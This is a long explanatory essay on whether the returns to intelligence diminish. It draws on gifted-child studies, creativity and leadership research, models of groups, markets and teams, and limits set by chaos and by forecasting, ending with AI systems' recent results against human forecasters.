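At these rates, the extra ability increases the number of patent holders by a larger proportion than the number of doctorates, but it adds three times as many doctorates as patent holders.

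The same contrast appears in real figures for the most able children. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) followed 320 SMPY participants from the top 1 in 10,000 and found that they pursued doctorates at over 50 times the usual rate. Lubinski and Benbow give later results for this group and for 259 similar children from Duke University's own talent search.

| Outcome | SMPY | Duke |
|---|---|---|
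| Doctorate | 44% | 37% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | 24% | 39% |
| At least one patent | 15% | 9% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% |

In the SMPY group, 15% had a patent, about 15 times the rate in the general population, but most had none, and more than nine in ten had no tenured post at a research university. Many of the others had good careers in other fields. For example, the two groups also include a Fortune 500 vice president and a lawyer who argued more than ten cases before the US Supreme Court. In a separate SMPY sample of 563 people from the top 1%, 160 (28%) had a patent or a refereed publication by the age of 48.

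In *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) had already compared 1,975 SMPY participants at age 33 and reached the same conclusion about doctorates, income, patents and tenure. In *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010) reject the idea that ability stops mattering beyond some level, and add that the pattern of a person's abilities also matters. Among the 563 participants, for example, mathematical and verbal scores explained 10.5% of the variation in which of four kinds of creative work they produced, and a test of spatial ability explained another 7.5%. Those who held patents tended to be better at spatial than verbal reasoning, while those who published in the humanities tended to be better at verbal reasoning.

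These results are strong evidence against a threshold at 120, or anywhere below about 135. They are much weaker evidence on whether returns diminish. On a bell curve, the average IQs of the top and bottom quarters of the top 1% are about 11 points apart, but the gap in SMPY is probably larger because its researchers made a special effort to find the most able children. Without knowing the size of that gap, nobody can calculate the return per IQ point and compare it with the return at lower IQs.

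### Schooling, early labels and luck

Lubinski and Benbow report that high scorers still do better by a similar margin after controlling for people's level of education and the calibre of the university they attended, which suggests that getting into better universities isn't the only reason for their success. Like adjusting lifespans for adult social position, these controls probably also remove some of the real benefit of ability.

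Early labelling is harder to rule out. Stanley wanted to help his participants as well as observe them, and a Nature (2016) feature reports his motto as "no more dry bones methodology". A child who learns at 12 that she is one in 10,000 may become more ambitious, and her parents and teachers may do more to help her. Families who enter a child for a talent search also probably value education more than most. Some of the large gap between SMPY participants and the general population may therefore not be due to ability.

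Labelling is less likely to explain the differences between quarters, because every participant got the label. It could do so only if the highest scorers got considerably more encouragement than the rest, which is possible. The Duke group had similar success without being part of Stanley's study, but it too came from a talent search. Random samples are a better check, and *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* reports that they show the same differences within the top 1%.

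Another comparison suggests that motivation and training can make up for some ability. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues) compared 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01% before age 13 with 586 graduate students at top-ranked American programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-30s the two groups were about equally successful, even though most of the graduate students probably had lower scores as children. The result also shows that a single test in childhood could identify a group as accomplished as the one that elite universities chose a decade later.

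Chance is unlikely to explain the differences in doctorates and patents. Each quarter contains about 575 people, so at the rates assumed above, about 29 in the bottom quarter and 79 in the top quarter would hold patents. The margin of error on the odds ratio would run from about 1.9 to 4.7, well above 1, the value that means no difference. Luck may still determine which people in the top quarter get a patent. For much rarer achievements, such as a Nobel Prize, a few thousand people are too few to show whether the quarters differ.

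### Terman's children

People have nonetheless drawn conclusions about Nobel Prizes from an older and smaller study. In 1921 and 1922 the psychologist Lewis Terman searched California schools for children with IQs of at least 140, roughly the top 0.5%. His study followed 856 boys and 672 girls until 1991. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but two boys whom Terman's team reportedly tested and turned away, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, each later won the prize in physics.

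This shows that a child can score below 140 on one IQ test and still become a great scientist. The test may have missed something, such as the spatial ability that predicted patents in SMPY, or the boys may have scored lower than they usually would. But it doesn't show that a higher IQ is no help. Suppose children above the cutoff were 50 times as likely as other children to win a Nobel Prize. The others outnumber them by 199 to 1, so about 80% of winners would still come from below the cutoff. And if one in a million of the others won, the chance of finding even one winner among Terman's 1,528 children would be only about 7%.

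When Terman and his colleagues compared the most and least successful men in his high-IQ group, they differed only slightly in childhood IQ, and much more in education and in traits such as persistence. So a very high IQ doesn't guarantee success. But even if IQ had a modest effect on success within the group, the difference in IQ would be small. If the two correlated at 0.1, the most successful fifth of the men would have scored only about three points higher than the least successful fifth.

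A better test uses everyone's earnings. Gensowski (2014), in *Personality, IQ, and Lifetime Earnings*, reconstructed the yearly earnings of 595 of the men from age 18 to 75. Among men with the same level of education, those who scored one SD higher in IQ earned about $160,000 more over their lives, compared with average lifetime earnings of $3.39 million. The estimate was nearly the same for men with and without postgraduate degrees. It was not statistically significant in either group alone, but Gensowski reports that it was significant when she combined them. Higher IQ also raised earnings indirectly by leading to more education.

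One SD within this group is only about 11 IQ points, so the direct return is roughly 6.5% per 15 points. Ganzach and colleagues found about 16% for an average American worker in an average job, which suggests that percentage returns are smaller at the top. But the comparison is rough. Gensowski capped earnings at the 97th percentile, which would hide any tendency for the ablest men to become extremely rich. Noise in very high childhood scores may also lower the estimated return.

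Personality made more difference than IQ. An extra standard deviation of conscientiousness was worth about $233,000 to men with at most a bachelor's degree and $572,000 to men with postgraduate degrees. These figures come from a working paper, and some changed before publication. The working paper put the total effect of conscientiousness at about $750,000, while the Los Angeles Times (2018) gives $567,000 from the later version.

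Among women with postgraduate degrees, higher IQ was associated with almost no change in their own earnings but about $475,000 less in family earnings. The difference came from husbands' earnings, which counted as zero for unmarried women. Highly educated women of this generation, born around 1910, were much less likely to marry. The apparent penalty for high ability therefore came from the marriage market, and we would learn little from it about women's earnings today.

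### The creativity threshold

Creative work is where people most often claim that ability stops mattering. According to the threshold hypothesis, creativity rises with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120, and the two are unrelated above that. Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020), in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*, trace the hypothesis to a misreading of the older idea that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for creativity.

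If ability sets an upper limit on creativity, the data can seem to show a threshold even when the returns to ability never diminish. Suppose ability is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a person's creativity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 up to their ability score. Average creativity is then half of ability, so each extra point of ability adds half a point of creativity on average, at every level. But creativity varies much more among people of high ability than among people of low ability, so the correlation between ability and creativity is 0.65 in the lower half of the ability range and only 0.31 in the upper half. A researcher who split the sample and compared the correlations would find something very like a threshold.

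Emanuel Jauk and colleagues avoided this problem in 2013 by looking at slopes. They used segmented regression, which fits two joined lines to the data and finds the IQ at which the slope changes. Their 297 participants took a common kind of creativity test, in which people think of as many ideas as they can, such as unusual uses for an everyday object. The breakpoint depended on how the researchers scored the answers:

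| Measure of creativity | Breakpoint |
|---|---|
| Number of ideas | IQ of about 85 |
| Originality of a person's two best ideas | IQ of about 100 |
| Originality across all of a person's ideas | IQ of about 120 |
| Creative achievements in real life | None found |

Intelligence continued to help up to higher IQs on harder measures of creativity. This makes sense if almost anyone of normal ability can list uses for a brick, but coming up with one good idea after another takes more ability. The exact IQ at which intelligence stopped helping on each measure is uncertain. In a sample of 297 people with a normal spread of IQs, only about 27 score above 120. A slope estimated from them alone would have a margin of error of about 0.9 SD of creativity per SD of IQ, so it could not show whether creativity levelled off above 120 or kept rising at a typical rate.

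Later studies disagree about whether there is a breakpoint. *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* used segmented regression on a larger sample and put the breakpoint at an IQ of 102. It also criticises earlier researchers for having fewer than 200 people per group and for trying different thresholds until one worked. *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence* found a breakpoint among Chinese children, above which the link weakened but did not disappear. Weiss and colleagues applied three methods that treat intelligence as continuous and found no threshold in either of their two samples. They blame the conflicting results mostly on poor statistical methods. Kyung Hee Kim's earlier meta-analysis of 21 studies, published in 2005, didn't support a threshold either, and found an average correlation of only about 0.17 between IQ and creativity scores.

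The IQ 120 threshold seems to reflect the tests researchers use rather than a real boundary in how people think, which should appear at the same IQ whichever test they use. More importantly, thinking of uses for a brick is a poor substitute for doing creative work. Jauk and colleagues found no threshold when they measured real achievements, and none appeared in SMPY's counts of patents and publications.

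### Leaders and their followers

Leadership provides better evidence that very high ability can be a disadvantage, because a theory predicted this before anyone tested it directly. In 1985, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that leaders have less influence when their followers are too far below them in intelligence to understand them, or when more intelligent people can challenge them.

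Simonton assumed that people can follow someone up to one SD above them. If Φ(z) is the share of the group that scores below z, measured in SDs above the group's average, a leader at z has net support of

[Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

The first bracket is the share of the group who are less able than the leader but can understand her, and the second is the share who are potential critics. Net support is highest when the leader is about 1.2 SDs above the group average (z = 0.5 + ln 2).

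| Leader's IQ (group average 100) | Can understand the leader | More able than the leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.1% | 50.0% | −15.9 |
| 110 | 37.8% | 25.2% | 12.6 |
| 118 | 30.6% | 11.5% | 19.1 |
| 130 | 13.6% | 2.3% | 11.3 |
| 145 | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.0 |

The IQ at which a leader's influence peaks doesn't depend much on how far above other people she can be and still be understood. If people could understand someone two standard deviations above them, the peak would move only from 118 to 120. The peak depends much more on the assumption that clever leaders can't or won't explain themselves simply. Without that assumption, a leader loses no followers by being cleverer, and her influence keeps rising with ability, although more and more slowly because fewer people are left for her to overtake.

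Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested the theory on middle managers in multinational companies. They expected the managers' subordinates to have an average IQ of about 106, so the theory predicted that leadership would peak at a manager IQ of 124. Each manager took a 12-minute intelligence test, and about eight colleagues, mostly subordinates, rated their leadership. Ratings of effective leadership, such as inspiring people and setting a clear strategy, rose with IQ to a peak at about 120 and then fell. The difference from 124 was within the margin of error. The managers' intelligence did not predict ratings of harmful styles. *The Psychologist*'s summary of the study says the cleverest managers were struggling to use good methods rather than using bad ones.

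The sample is small for such a conclusion. Antonakis and colleagues studied 379 managers but had complete data on only 171, whose average IQ was 111. Judging by the average and spread of their scores, about 38 would have been above the peak, and only about ten above an IQ of 128, where the decline was clearest. The squared term also forces the fitted curve to be symmetrical, so the steep rise among the less able managers helps produce the fall among the most able. The researchers used nearly 40 predictors, a large number for 171 people, though they checked for overfitting by predicting each manager's ratings from the data on all the others. Leaving out intelligence made those predictions about 11% worse.

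Selection could also bend the curve, as it can in a school that admits pupils for either ability or determination. Managers with modest IQs may have got their jobs because they are good with people, while very able managers who are also good with people may soon be promoted out of middle management.

Even if the peak is real, it concerns what colleagues think of a leader, which may differ from what the leader achieves. Antonakis and colleagues warn against concluding that high intelligence doesn't matter for leadership. Among US presidents, they report a correlation of 0.55 between estimated intelligence and historians' ratings of performance, though the brightest presidents tended to win their elections by the narrowest margins. Most of these presidents never took an IQ test, and historians may overestimate the intelligence of presidents they admire. Antonakis and colleagues also cite evidence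 that people in the top 1% of ability are overrepresented among Fortune 500 chief executives. They expect the peak to come at a higher level of intelligence for such leaders, whose work depends less on getting along with subordinates.

The theory also predicts that the best IQ for a leader rises with the group's average IQ, and is about 128 for a group that averages 110. Testing this would require measuring both the leader's and the followers' intelligence, but Antonakis and colleagues had to estimate the followers' from the kind of work that people in such firms usually do.

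## When the value of ability depends on other people's ability

In Simonton's theory of leadership, the best IQ for a leader depends on how able the followers are. Many other returns to ability also depend on the ability of the people or animals nearby. An able individual may win something a rival would otherwise have had, or may produce something others can share. Comparisons between individuals rarely separate these two kinds of gain, although the two have opposite implications for what happens when a whole population becomes more able.

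### Positional advantage

A positional advantage comes from being better than one's rivals, so improving brings no advantage if everyone improves equally. In chess, for example, a player rated the same as her opponents has an expected score of 50%. If her rating rises by 100 points, her expected score rises to 64%. The next three gains of 100 points raise it to 76%, 85% and 91%, so her returns diminish. But if every player improves by 100 points, the average score is still 50%, however skilled the players already were.

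Other advantages of ability leave the group better off overall. A farmer who recognises a crop disease early saves her own harvest without taking anything from her neighbours. If they copy her, the district gains more than she does.

Many advantages depend partly on how one compares with others. An employer who hires the applicants with the highest test scores should get more output per worker, but other employers then have to choose from the rest. If every employer hires this way, total output rises only if able people move into jobs where ability makes more difference.

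Selection gradients can't separate the two kinds of advantage either, because they use relative fitness, which averages 1 in any population. In the mosquitofish ponds, each offspring had only one father, so better navigation by every male might have produced no more young. A chickadee that remembers its own food stores may survive without taking food from another bird. Both abilities can have a positive gradient, but only the chickadee's would clearly help the population if all its members improved.

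### Producers and scroungers

Animals that feed in groups can search for food themselves or watch for others to find it. Biologists model this choice as a producer-scrounger game, in which producers search for food and scroungers share what the producers find.

Suppose a flock has ten birds, and each producer finds a patch of 20 seeds every hour. She eats four seeds before the scroungers arrive, then shares the other 16 equally with all of them.

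| Scroungers in the flock | Seeds per producer | Seeds per scrounger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 72 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 19.2 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 1.6 |

In a flock of ten, a lone scrounger does very well because it can feed at nine patches. Scrounging should therefore spread until the flock has seven scroungers and three producers, when each bird gets six seeds. Although each producer eats more when there are fewer scroungers, searching becomes less worthwhile relative to scrounging as more birds search.

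Now suppose one of the three producers becomes able to find two patches an hour. The second patch gives her six more seeds and the scroungers 14 between them. She keeps only 30% of the extra food, so a researcher who measured only her own gain would greatly underestimate what her ability is worth to the flock.

### Copying what others have learned

Copying knowledge, unlike taking seeds, doesn't leave less for anyone else. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, nevertheless showed that copying may leave a population no fitter than before. He imagined a species, the snerdwump, whose environment sometimes changes. Some snerdwumps learn for themselves which behaviour suits the current environment, though the learning itself lowers their fitness somewhat. Others copy a random member of the previous generation, whose information may be out of date.

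The fitness of individual learners and copiers is

individual learners: w + b(1 − c)

copiers: w + b(1 − p)(1 − u)/(1 − p(1 − u))

Here w is fitness without any information, b is the benefit of behaving correctly, and c is the share of that benefit used up in finding out which behavior is correct. The variable p is the share of the population that copies, and u is the chance that the environment is reset at random in a given generation.

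If w and b are both 1, c is 0.5 and u is 0.1, individual learners have a fitness of 1.5 and the first copier has 1.9, so copying spreads. But as fewer snerdwumps check the environment, the copied information gets older and less reliable. When 89% of the population copies, copiers also have a fitness of 1.5, so copying stops spreading and average fitness is the same as if nobody copied.

A researcher who compared individuals at that point would find no advantage in being able to learn for oneself. Yet the whole population's fitness gain above 1 depends on the 11% who learn for themselves. If finding the answer became easier, so that c fell to 0.4, everyone's fitness would rise to 1.6, including that of copiers who could never have found the answer themselves. Learning ability can therefore benefit a population greatly even when it is only weakly related to fitness within that population.

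Rogers concluded that the benefits of human culture must come from something his model leaves out. Selective copying is one possibility. *Rogers' paradox recast and resolved* considers a "critical social learner", which copies first and learns for itself only if copying fails. In the example above, if every snerdwump did this and could check a copied behaviour without losing fitness, 95% would copy correctly and the other 5% would give up some fitness to learn for themselves. Average fitness would rise to 1.975. The same paper also finds that where animals live in relation to one another can change Rogers' original result. *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners* finds that copying can raise a population's fitness when individuals combine it with their own learning and can specialise. Human culture has a further advantage because improvements accumulate over generations.

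### Superstars

In some markets, a small difference in talent brings a very large difference in income. The economist Sherwin Rosen argued in 1981 that this happens when customers don't regard several mediocre performances as a substitute for one excellent one and technology also lets the best performer serve many customers with little extra effort.

As an extreme example, suppose listeners will pay €10.50 to hear the best singer and €10 to hear the second best. If each fills a 1,000-seat hall, the best singer earns €10,500 and the other €10,000, a difference of 5%. Now suppose both sell recordings that cost nothing to copy, and a million listeners each want just one recording. Even if the second singer cuts her price almost to zero, the best can charge nearly €0.50 more and still sell to everyone. The best singer then earns about €500,000 and the second almost nothing.

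If both singers improve enough that listeners value each recording at €1 more, the best singer still earns about €500,000, because the gap between them has not changed. The singers' incomes are positional, but their improvement still adds €1 million to the total value listeners get from the music.

So even if income rises steeply with ability, the quality of people's work may not. In the example, talent makes the same small difference to each performance before and after recording is invented. Real markets are less extreme because listeners have different tastes and want more than one recording. But the same mechanism may help explain why top earners' pay can keep rising when their average ability does not.

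### Chains of tasks

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built on Rosen's idea that quality multiplies, but applied it to people who work together. He named his model after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, because one faulty part can make all the others worthless. Leaving out capital, expected output is

Y = nB × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

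where n is the number of tasks, B is output per worker if nobody makes a mistake, and each q is the share of the product's value that survives one worker's task. In the simplest case, q is the chance that the worker does the task correctly.

With ten tasks, the whole product succeeds 35% of the time if each worker is 90% reliable, 60% of the time at 95%, and 90% of the time at 99%. Returns to reliability are increasing here, since the first improvement of five percentage points adds 25 points to the success rate and the next four add 30.

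In Kremer's model, increasing returns to skill come from everyone improving together. If one worker improves while her nine colleagues stay the same, output rises in a straight line with her reliability, and the line is steeper when her colleagues are more reliable. Raising her reliability from 90% to 95% adds about two percentage points to the team's success rate if the other nine are 90% reliable, and nearly five if they are 99% reliable. Firms with good workers should therefore pay more for another good one, so people in the model end up working with others of similar skill. An able person then gains both from her own work and from having better colleagues, and her pay rises steeply with skill.

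Whether returns still increase depends on how reliability relates to ability. Suppose each further step in ability halves the error rate:

| Errors per task | Chance that all ten tasks succeed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 2.5% | 78% |
| 1.25% | 88% |

The first two halvings add 24 and 25 percentage points, but the next two add only 18 and 10. Workers who already make very few mistakes have little left to gain from making the same product more reliably.

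Kremer shows that firms with more skilled workers should choose technologies with more tasks, which restores the value of further improvement. If workers complete each task correctly 99% of the time, a product with 100 tasks succeeds only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds 90% of the time. This resembles the finding that ability raises pay partly by moving people into more complex jobs.

The model fits several facts, such as that secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at local banks, and that rich countries specialise in complicated products such as aircraft. Kremer accepts that each fact could have other causes. The model assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs are no substitute for a good one. That is less true where a second worker can catch the first one's mistakes. The variable q measures reliability at a task, which depends on training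 and care as well as intelligence.

### Intelligence in teams

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) found only a weak relationship between a group's average IQ and its performance. They put 699 people into 192 groups of two to five and gave the groups tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. If people's abilities multiplied in every team, average IQ should predict group performance very well.

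Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor explained about 43% of the variation in scores. The researchers called this factor *c*, for collective intelligence. *c* correlated at only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. Groups scored higher on *c* if their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes and shared the talking evenly.

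In the second of their two studies, Woolley and colleagues also gave an architectural design task to 63 people working alone. Performance correlated at 0.33 with intelligence for individuals and at 0.18 with average intelligence for groups. This difference is consistent with intelligence being just as valuable in groups, because averages vary less than individual scores. In random groups of three, the SD of average IQ is only 58% of the SD of individual IQ. If each point of average IQ helped a group as much as each IQ point helped a person working alone, and performance scores were equally spread out in both cases, the expected correlation for groups would be 0.19.

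Researchers still disagree about whether *c* exists. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) found that every attempt by independent researchers to reproduce it had failed at least partly, while every attempt involving Woolley's team had succeeded. Across eight samples, *c* correlated at 0.26 with performance on later tasks. In the five samples that also measured individual IQ, the group's average IQ correlated with performance at 0.06, compared with 0.28 in earlier research on groups. But most of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably.

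*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence. This factor depended most on how members worked together, which Carnegie Mellon University described as about twice as important as individual skill. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) object in *High-performing teams* that Riedl's team included only its own studies, about half of them published. Their experiment favoured two factors, but it had only 29 groups. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) also analysed 22 studies of 1,356 groups in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, and now favour a hierarchy with three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning.

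The choice of tasks probably explains some of the disagreement. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, point out that typing together or planning a shopping trip is little like taking an intelligence test. They cite other research in which individual intelligence does predict group performance on problems with one correct answer. They also note that the test of judging emotions partly measures vocabulary, so social skill may not fully explain its link with *c*.

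These studies therefore show that cooperation matters, but not that intelligence matters less in a team than for people working alone. They also don't establish whether returns diminish as a team's average intelligence rises.

### Too much talent

Professional sport offers better data on how a team's results change as it gains talent, although the talent is athletic. In 2014 Roderick Swaab and colleagues reported that basketball and football teams did better with more top players up to a point, but did worse with more beyond that. They suggested that top players compete for status and cooperate less. They found no such decline in baseball, which requires less coordination.

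*Never Too Much* (Gula, Vaci and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the basketball data, which covered ten seasons of the National Basketball Association (NBA). A curve with a squared term peaked when 52% of a team were top players, but only 27 of the 297 team records lay beyond the peak. When the researchers fitted separate straight lines to less talented and more talented teams, the line for the more talented teams was flat.

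They then examined 1,417 team records from 64 seasons. The squared term again produced a peak, this time with only 13 records beyond it, but the second straight line still rose. A logarithmic curve, which keeps rising but flattens, usually fitted better than one with a peak. The basketball evidence therefore supports diminishing returns and gives little reason to think that more talent does harm.

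Part of the flattening could come from measuring success in wins. No team can win more than all its games, and a league's teams always win half their games on average. Another star may improve a team's play by as much as the last one did but add fewer wins because the team was already winning most of its games.

### Test scores and national output

The economist Garett Jones argues that a nation's average test scores affect its prosperity much more than a person's own score affects their pay. His explanation extends Kremer's model. Collins's *O-ring and foolproof sectors* describes an economy with two kinds of work. In the O-ring sector, one weak worker can ruin the product. In the "foolproof" sector, which includes cleaning and gardening, less skilled workers are just slower, so two of them can replace one skilled worker.

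Skilled workers can take jobs in either sector, so both have to pay them the same. Suppose workers in the O-ring sector do each of ten tasks with 99% reliability in one country and 95% in another. Output per worker, and therefore the skilled wage, is 90% of the maximum in the first country and 60% in the second. A gardener who works 80% as fast as a skilled worker earns 80% of the skilled wage, or 72% of the maximum in the first country and 48% in the second. Skill makes a modest difference to pay within each country, but the gardener in the first country earns more than the skilled worker in the second.

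If Jones is right, comparisons of people within one country greatly underestimate what a population would gain from higher ability. The example shows that this is possible, but it is hard to confirm with national data.

*Nonlinear Effects of Cognitive Ability on Economic Productivity* compared countries' results on international school tests with measures such as gross domestic product (GDP) and scientific achievement. Productivity rose more steeply with test scores among higher-scoring countries. This could reflect increasing returns, or, as with personal income, a constant percentage gain per point, which also produces larger and larger gains in dollars.

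The test data are a more basic problem. The best-known tables of national IQ, compiled by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, combine results from different tests, years and age groups. Some national averages come from small, unrepresentative samples, and the compilers estimated figures for many countries with no test results from those of neighbouring countries. When a test written for one culture is used in another, it may also measure familiarity with the test's language and kinds of question, so a difference in average scores need not be a difference in ability. International school tests use better samples, but they measure what pupils have learned and miss children who have left school.

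Even accurate scores would not show what causes what. Richer countries can afford better food, health care and schools, all of which can raise test scores. Test scores rose too quickly in the twentieth century for genes to be the cause, so large differences between countries could be a result of economic development as well as a cause of it. Good government could also raise both scores and output. Neighbouring countries share much of their history, so they aren't independent evidence.

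In Kremer's model, when employers can't observe skill perfectly, education pays better if other people are educated too, because a worker is then more likely to have skilled colleagues. Two populations with the same natural ability could therefore end up with very different levels of skill and income.

Migration separates the effect of a person's ability on pay from the effect of the country. Workers who move from a poor country to a rich one often earn several times as much for similar work, long before their abilities could have changed much, so most of the increase must come from their surroundings. Jones's model predicts this because migrants join an economy with more skilled workers, but so does any account in which rich countries have better equipment, laws or infrastructure.

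## How chance, task ceilings and missing inputs limit what intelligence can add

A migrant's pay can rise several times over while her ability stays the same. Greater ability can also make little difference to a result when nobody could do the task any better, when the outcome depends on events no one can foresee, or when the work takes time or has to wait for materials or measurements.

### Games with a best possible move

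Two people who play noughts and crosses perfectly always draw, and most adults can learn to play perfectly. A genius has no advantage over a careful ten-year-old at this game. In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that draughts also ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

Nobody has solved chess, but the strongest chess programs, called engines, draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position. The most likely explanation is that chess is also a draw with perfect play and that engines now rarely make a losing mistake. Because of these draws, organisers of engine tournaments usually start games from lopsided positions to get more wins and losses.

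Suppose a player faces a perfect opponent, loses whenever she makes a serious mistake, and otherwise draws. If she makes a serious mistake in 40% of her games, she scores 30% of the points. Cutting her mistakes to 20% of games raises her score to 40%, and cutting them to 10% and then 5% raises it to 45% and 47.5%. Each halving gains her half as much as the last, and no amount of ability will take her above 50%.

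However, frequent draws don't prove that players have reached the ceiling, because the best performance so far can be far below the best possible. In the 1920s the world champion José Raúl Capablanca worried that the best players would soon draw every game, but they were still far from perfect play. A computer beat Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, and chess engines have since moved hundreds of rating points ahead of any human.

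### Chaos

In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until they change the whole outcome. The weather is the usual example. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. If the error starts at size e and the forecast becomes useless at size E, it lasts for

T = 2 log₂(E/e) days

Measurements ten times more accurate divide the starting error e by ten, which extends the forecast by 2 log₂(10), or about 6.6 days. The next tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 days. A forecast whose error starts at 1% of the size that would make it useless lasts about 13 days, and doubling that to about 27 days takes measurements a hundred times more accurate.

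This calculation assumes a perfect understanding of how the weather works. A cleverer meteorologist can correct mistakes in the model, but once there are none left, only better measurements will extend the forecast. In the real atmosphere, those measurements may add less time than the calculation suggests. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that small-scale errors grow faster than large-scale ones, so each improvement in measurement adds less time than the last. If the first tenfold improvement added 6.6 days and each later one added half as much as the one before, all of them together would add only about 13 days.

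Chaotic systems are still predictable in some ways. Nobody can know whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. People can also make themselves less dependent on forecasts. A farmer who can't predict a drought can still build a reservoir, and intelligence may help her more with building it than with predicting the drought.

### Irreducible error in forecasts of world events

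Nobody has an equation for elections or wars, so researchers judge how predictable they are from the scores of people who try to predict them. A common measure is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event's true probability, given the available information, is p, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

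The first term is the irreducible error. For an event with a 70% chance, it is 0.21, and even a forecaster who says 70% can't expect to do better. The expected error is 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, 0.22 for 60% and 0.2125 for 65%. Halving the distance from the true probability removes three quarters of the avoidable error, so each further halving reduces the error by much less.

The floor depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose an unpublished poll would show that the chance is either 90% or 50%, each equally likely. Someone who had seen the poll could expect an average score of 0.17. Intelligence can help a forecaster find information that lowers the floor, but it can't take her below it.

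From 2011 to 2015 the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran large forecasting tournaments with funding from the American intelligence community. Among 743 of the forecasters studied, scores on a test of abstract reasoning correlated with accuracy at a little over 0.2. How often people updated their forecasts predicted accuracy much better, with a correlation of nearly 0.5.

Tetlock reports that ordinary forecasters scored higher than about 70% of the population on tests of intelligence and knowledge, while "superforecasters", the top 2%, scored higher than about 80%. On an IQ scale, those scores are roughly 108 and 113. The five-point gap is close to what a linear relationship between ability and accuracy would produce, so it doesn't show that ability stops mattering. With a correlation of 0.2, the most accurate 2% should be about half a standard deviation above the average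 forecaster in ability. That is seven points if forecasters vary as much as the general population, and less if they vary less.

Superforecasters were nevertheless much better than other people. In a 2015 study described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Most people were therefore well short of the limit. But superforecasters also practised more and worked in teams together, so ability explains only part of their lead.

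In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even the best possible forecasts would have a high error, and that human forecasters are already close to that limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially when those people work in teams and use simple automated tools.

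### AI systems against the best human forecasters

AI systems have improved quickly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest run by the forecasting website Metaculus. In June 2025 the best one came 25th. By September, a system from the British company Mantic was eighth out of 549 contestants, according to a press report reprinted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). A system from another company, Preseen, came third in spring 2026. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth, with humans third and fourth.

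Winning a forecasting cup is weak evidence of being the best forecaster. A cup has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always gives the true probability while another is always ten percentage points off. Over fifty unrelated questions, the worse forecaster will still get the better total Brier score about 22% of the time. The better forecaster would need about 230 questions to win 95% of the time. With hundreds of contestants, the winner is probably lucky as well as good.

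In larger comparisons, AI comes close to the best human forecasters but is not clearly ahead. Metaculus (2026) tested 173 AI systems on 297 questions between January and April 2026, and its professional forecasters still did better. In a press release that February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would pass the professionals by mid-2027. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI had probably matched skilled humans on the institute's own test, ForecastBench. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* describes a ForecastBench ranking in which the superforecasters' median still came first, but its lead over the top AI systems was within the margin of error. Lightning Rod sells forecasting AI, and it acknowledges that the human panel last made forecasts in 2024, on different questions.

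Earlier claims of parity deserve less trust because many came from testing AI on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the answers can leak into such tests. AI may also still be weaker on questions that matter more to decision makers, such as how a new law would change the crime rate. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

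These results don't yet refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, because parity is consistent with that. Their prediction was also especially about teams with tools, while the cup ranks individual entries. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, nevertheless lists the forecasting prediction among those that events have falsified or soon will falsify, and compares it to the history of chess. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a chess position contains everything a player needs to know, whereas an election may be decided by a scandal that nobody has discovered yet.

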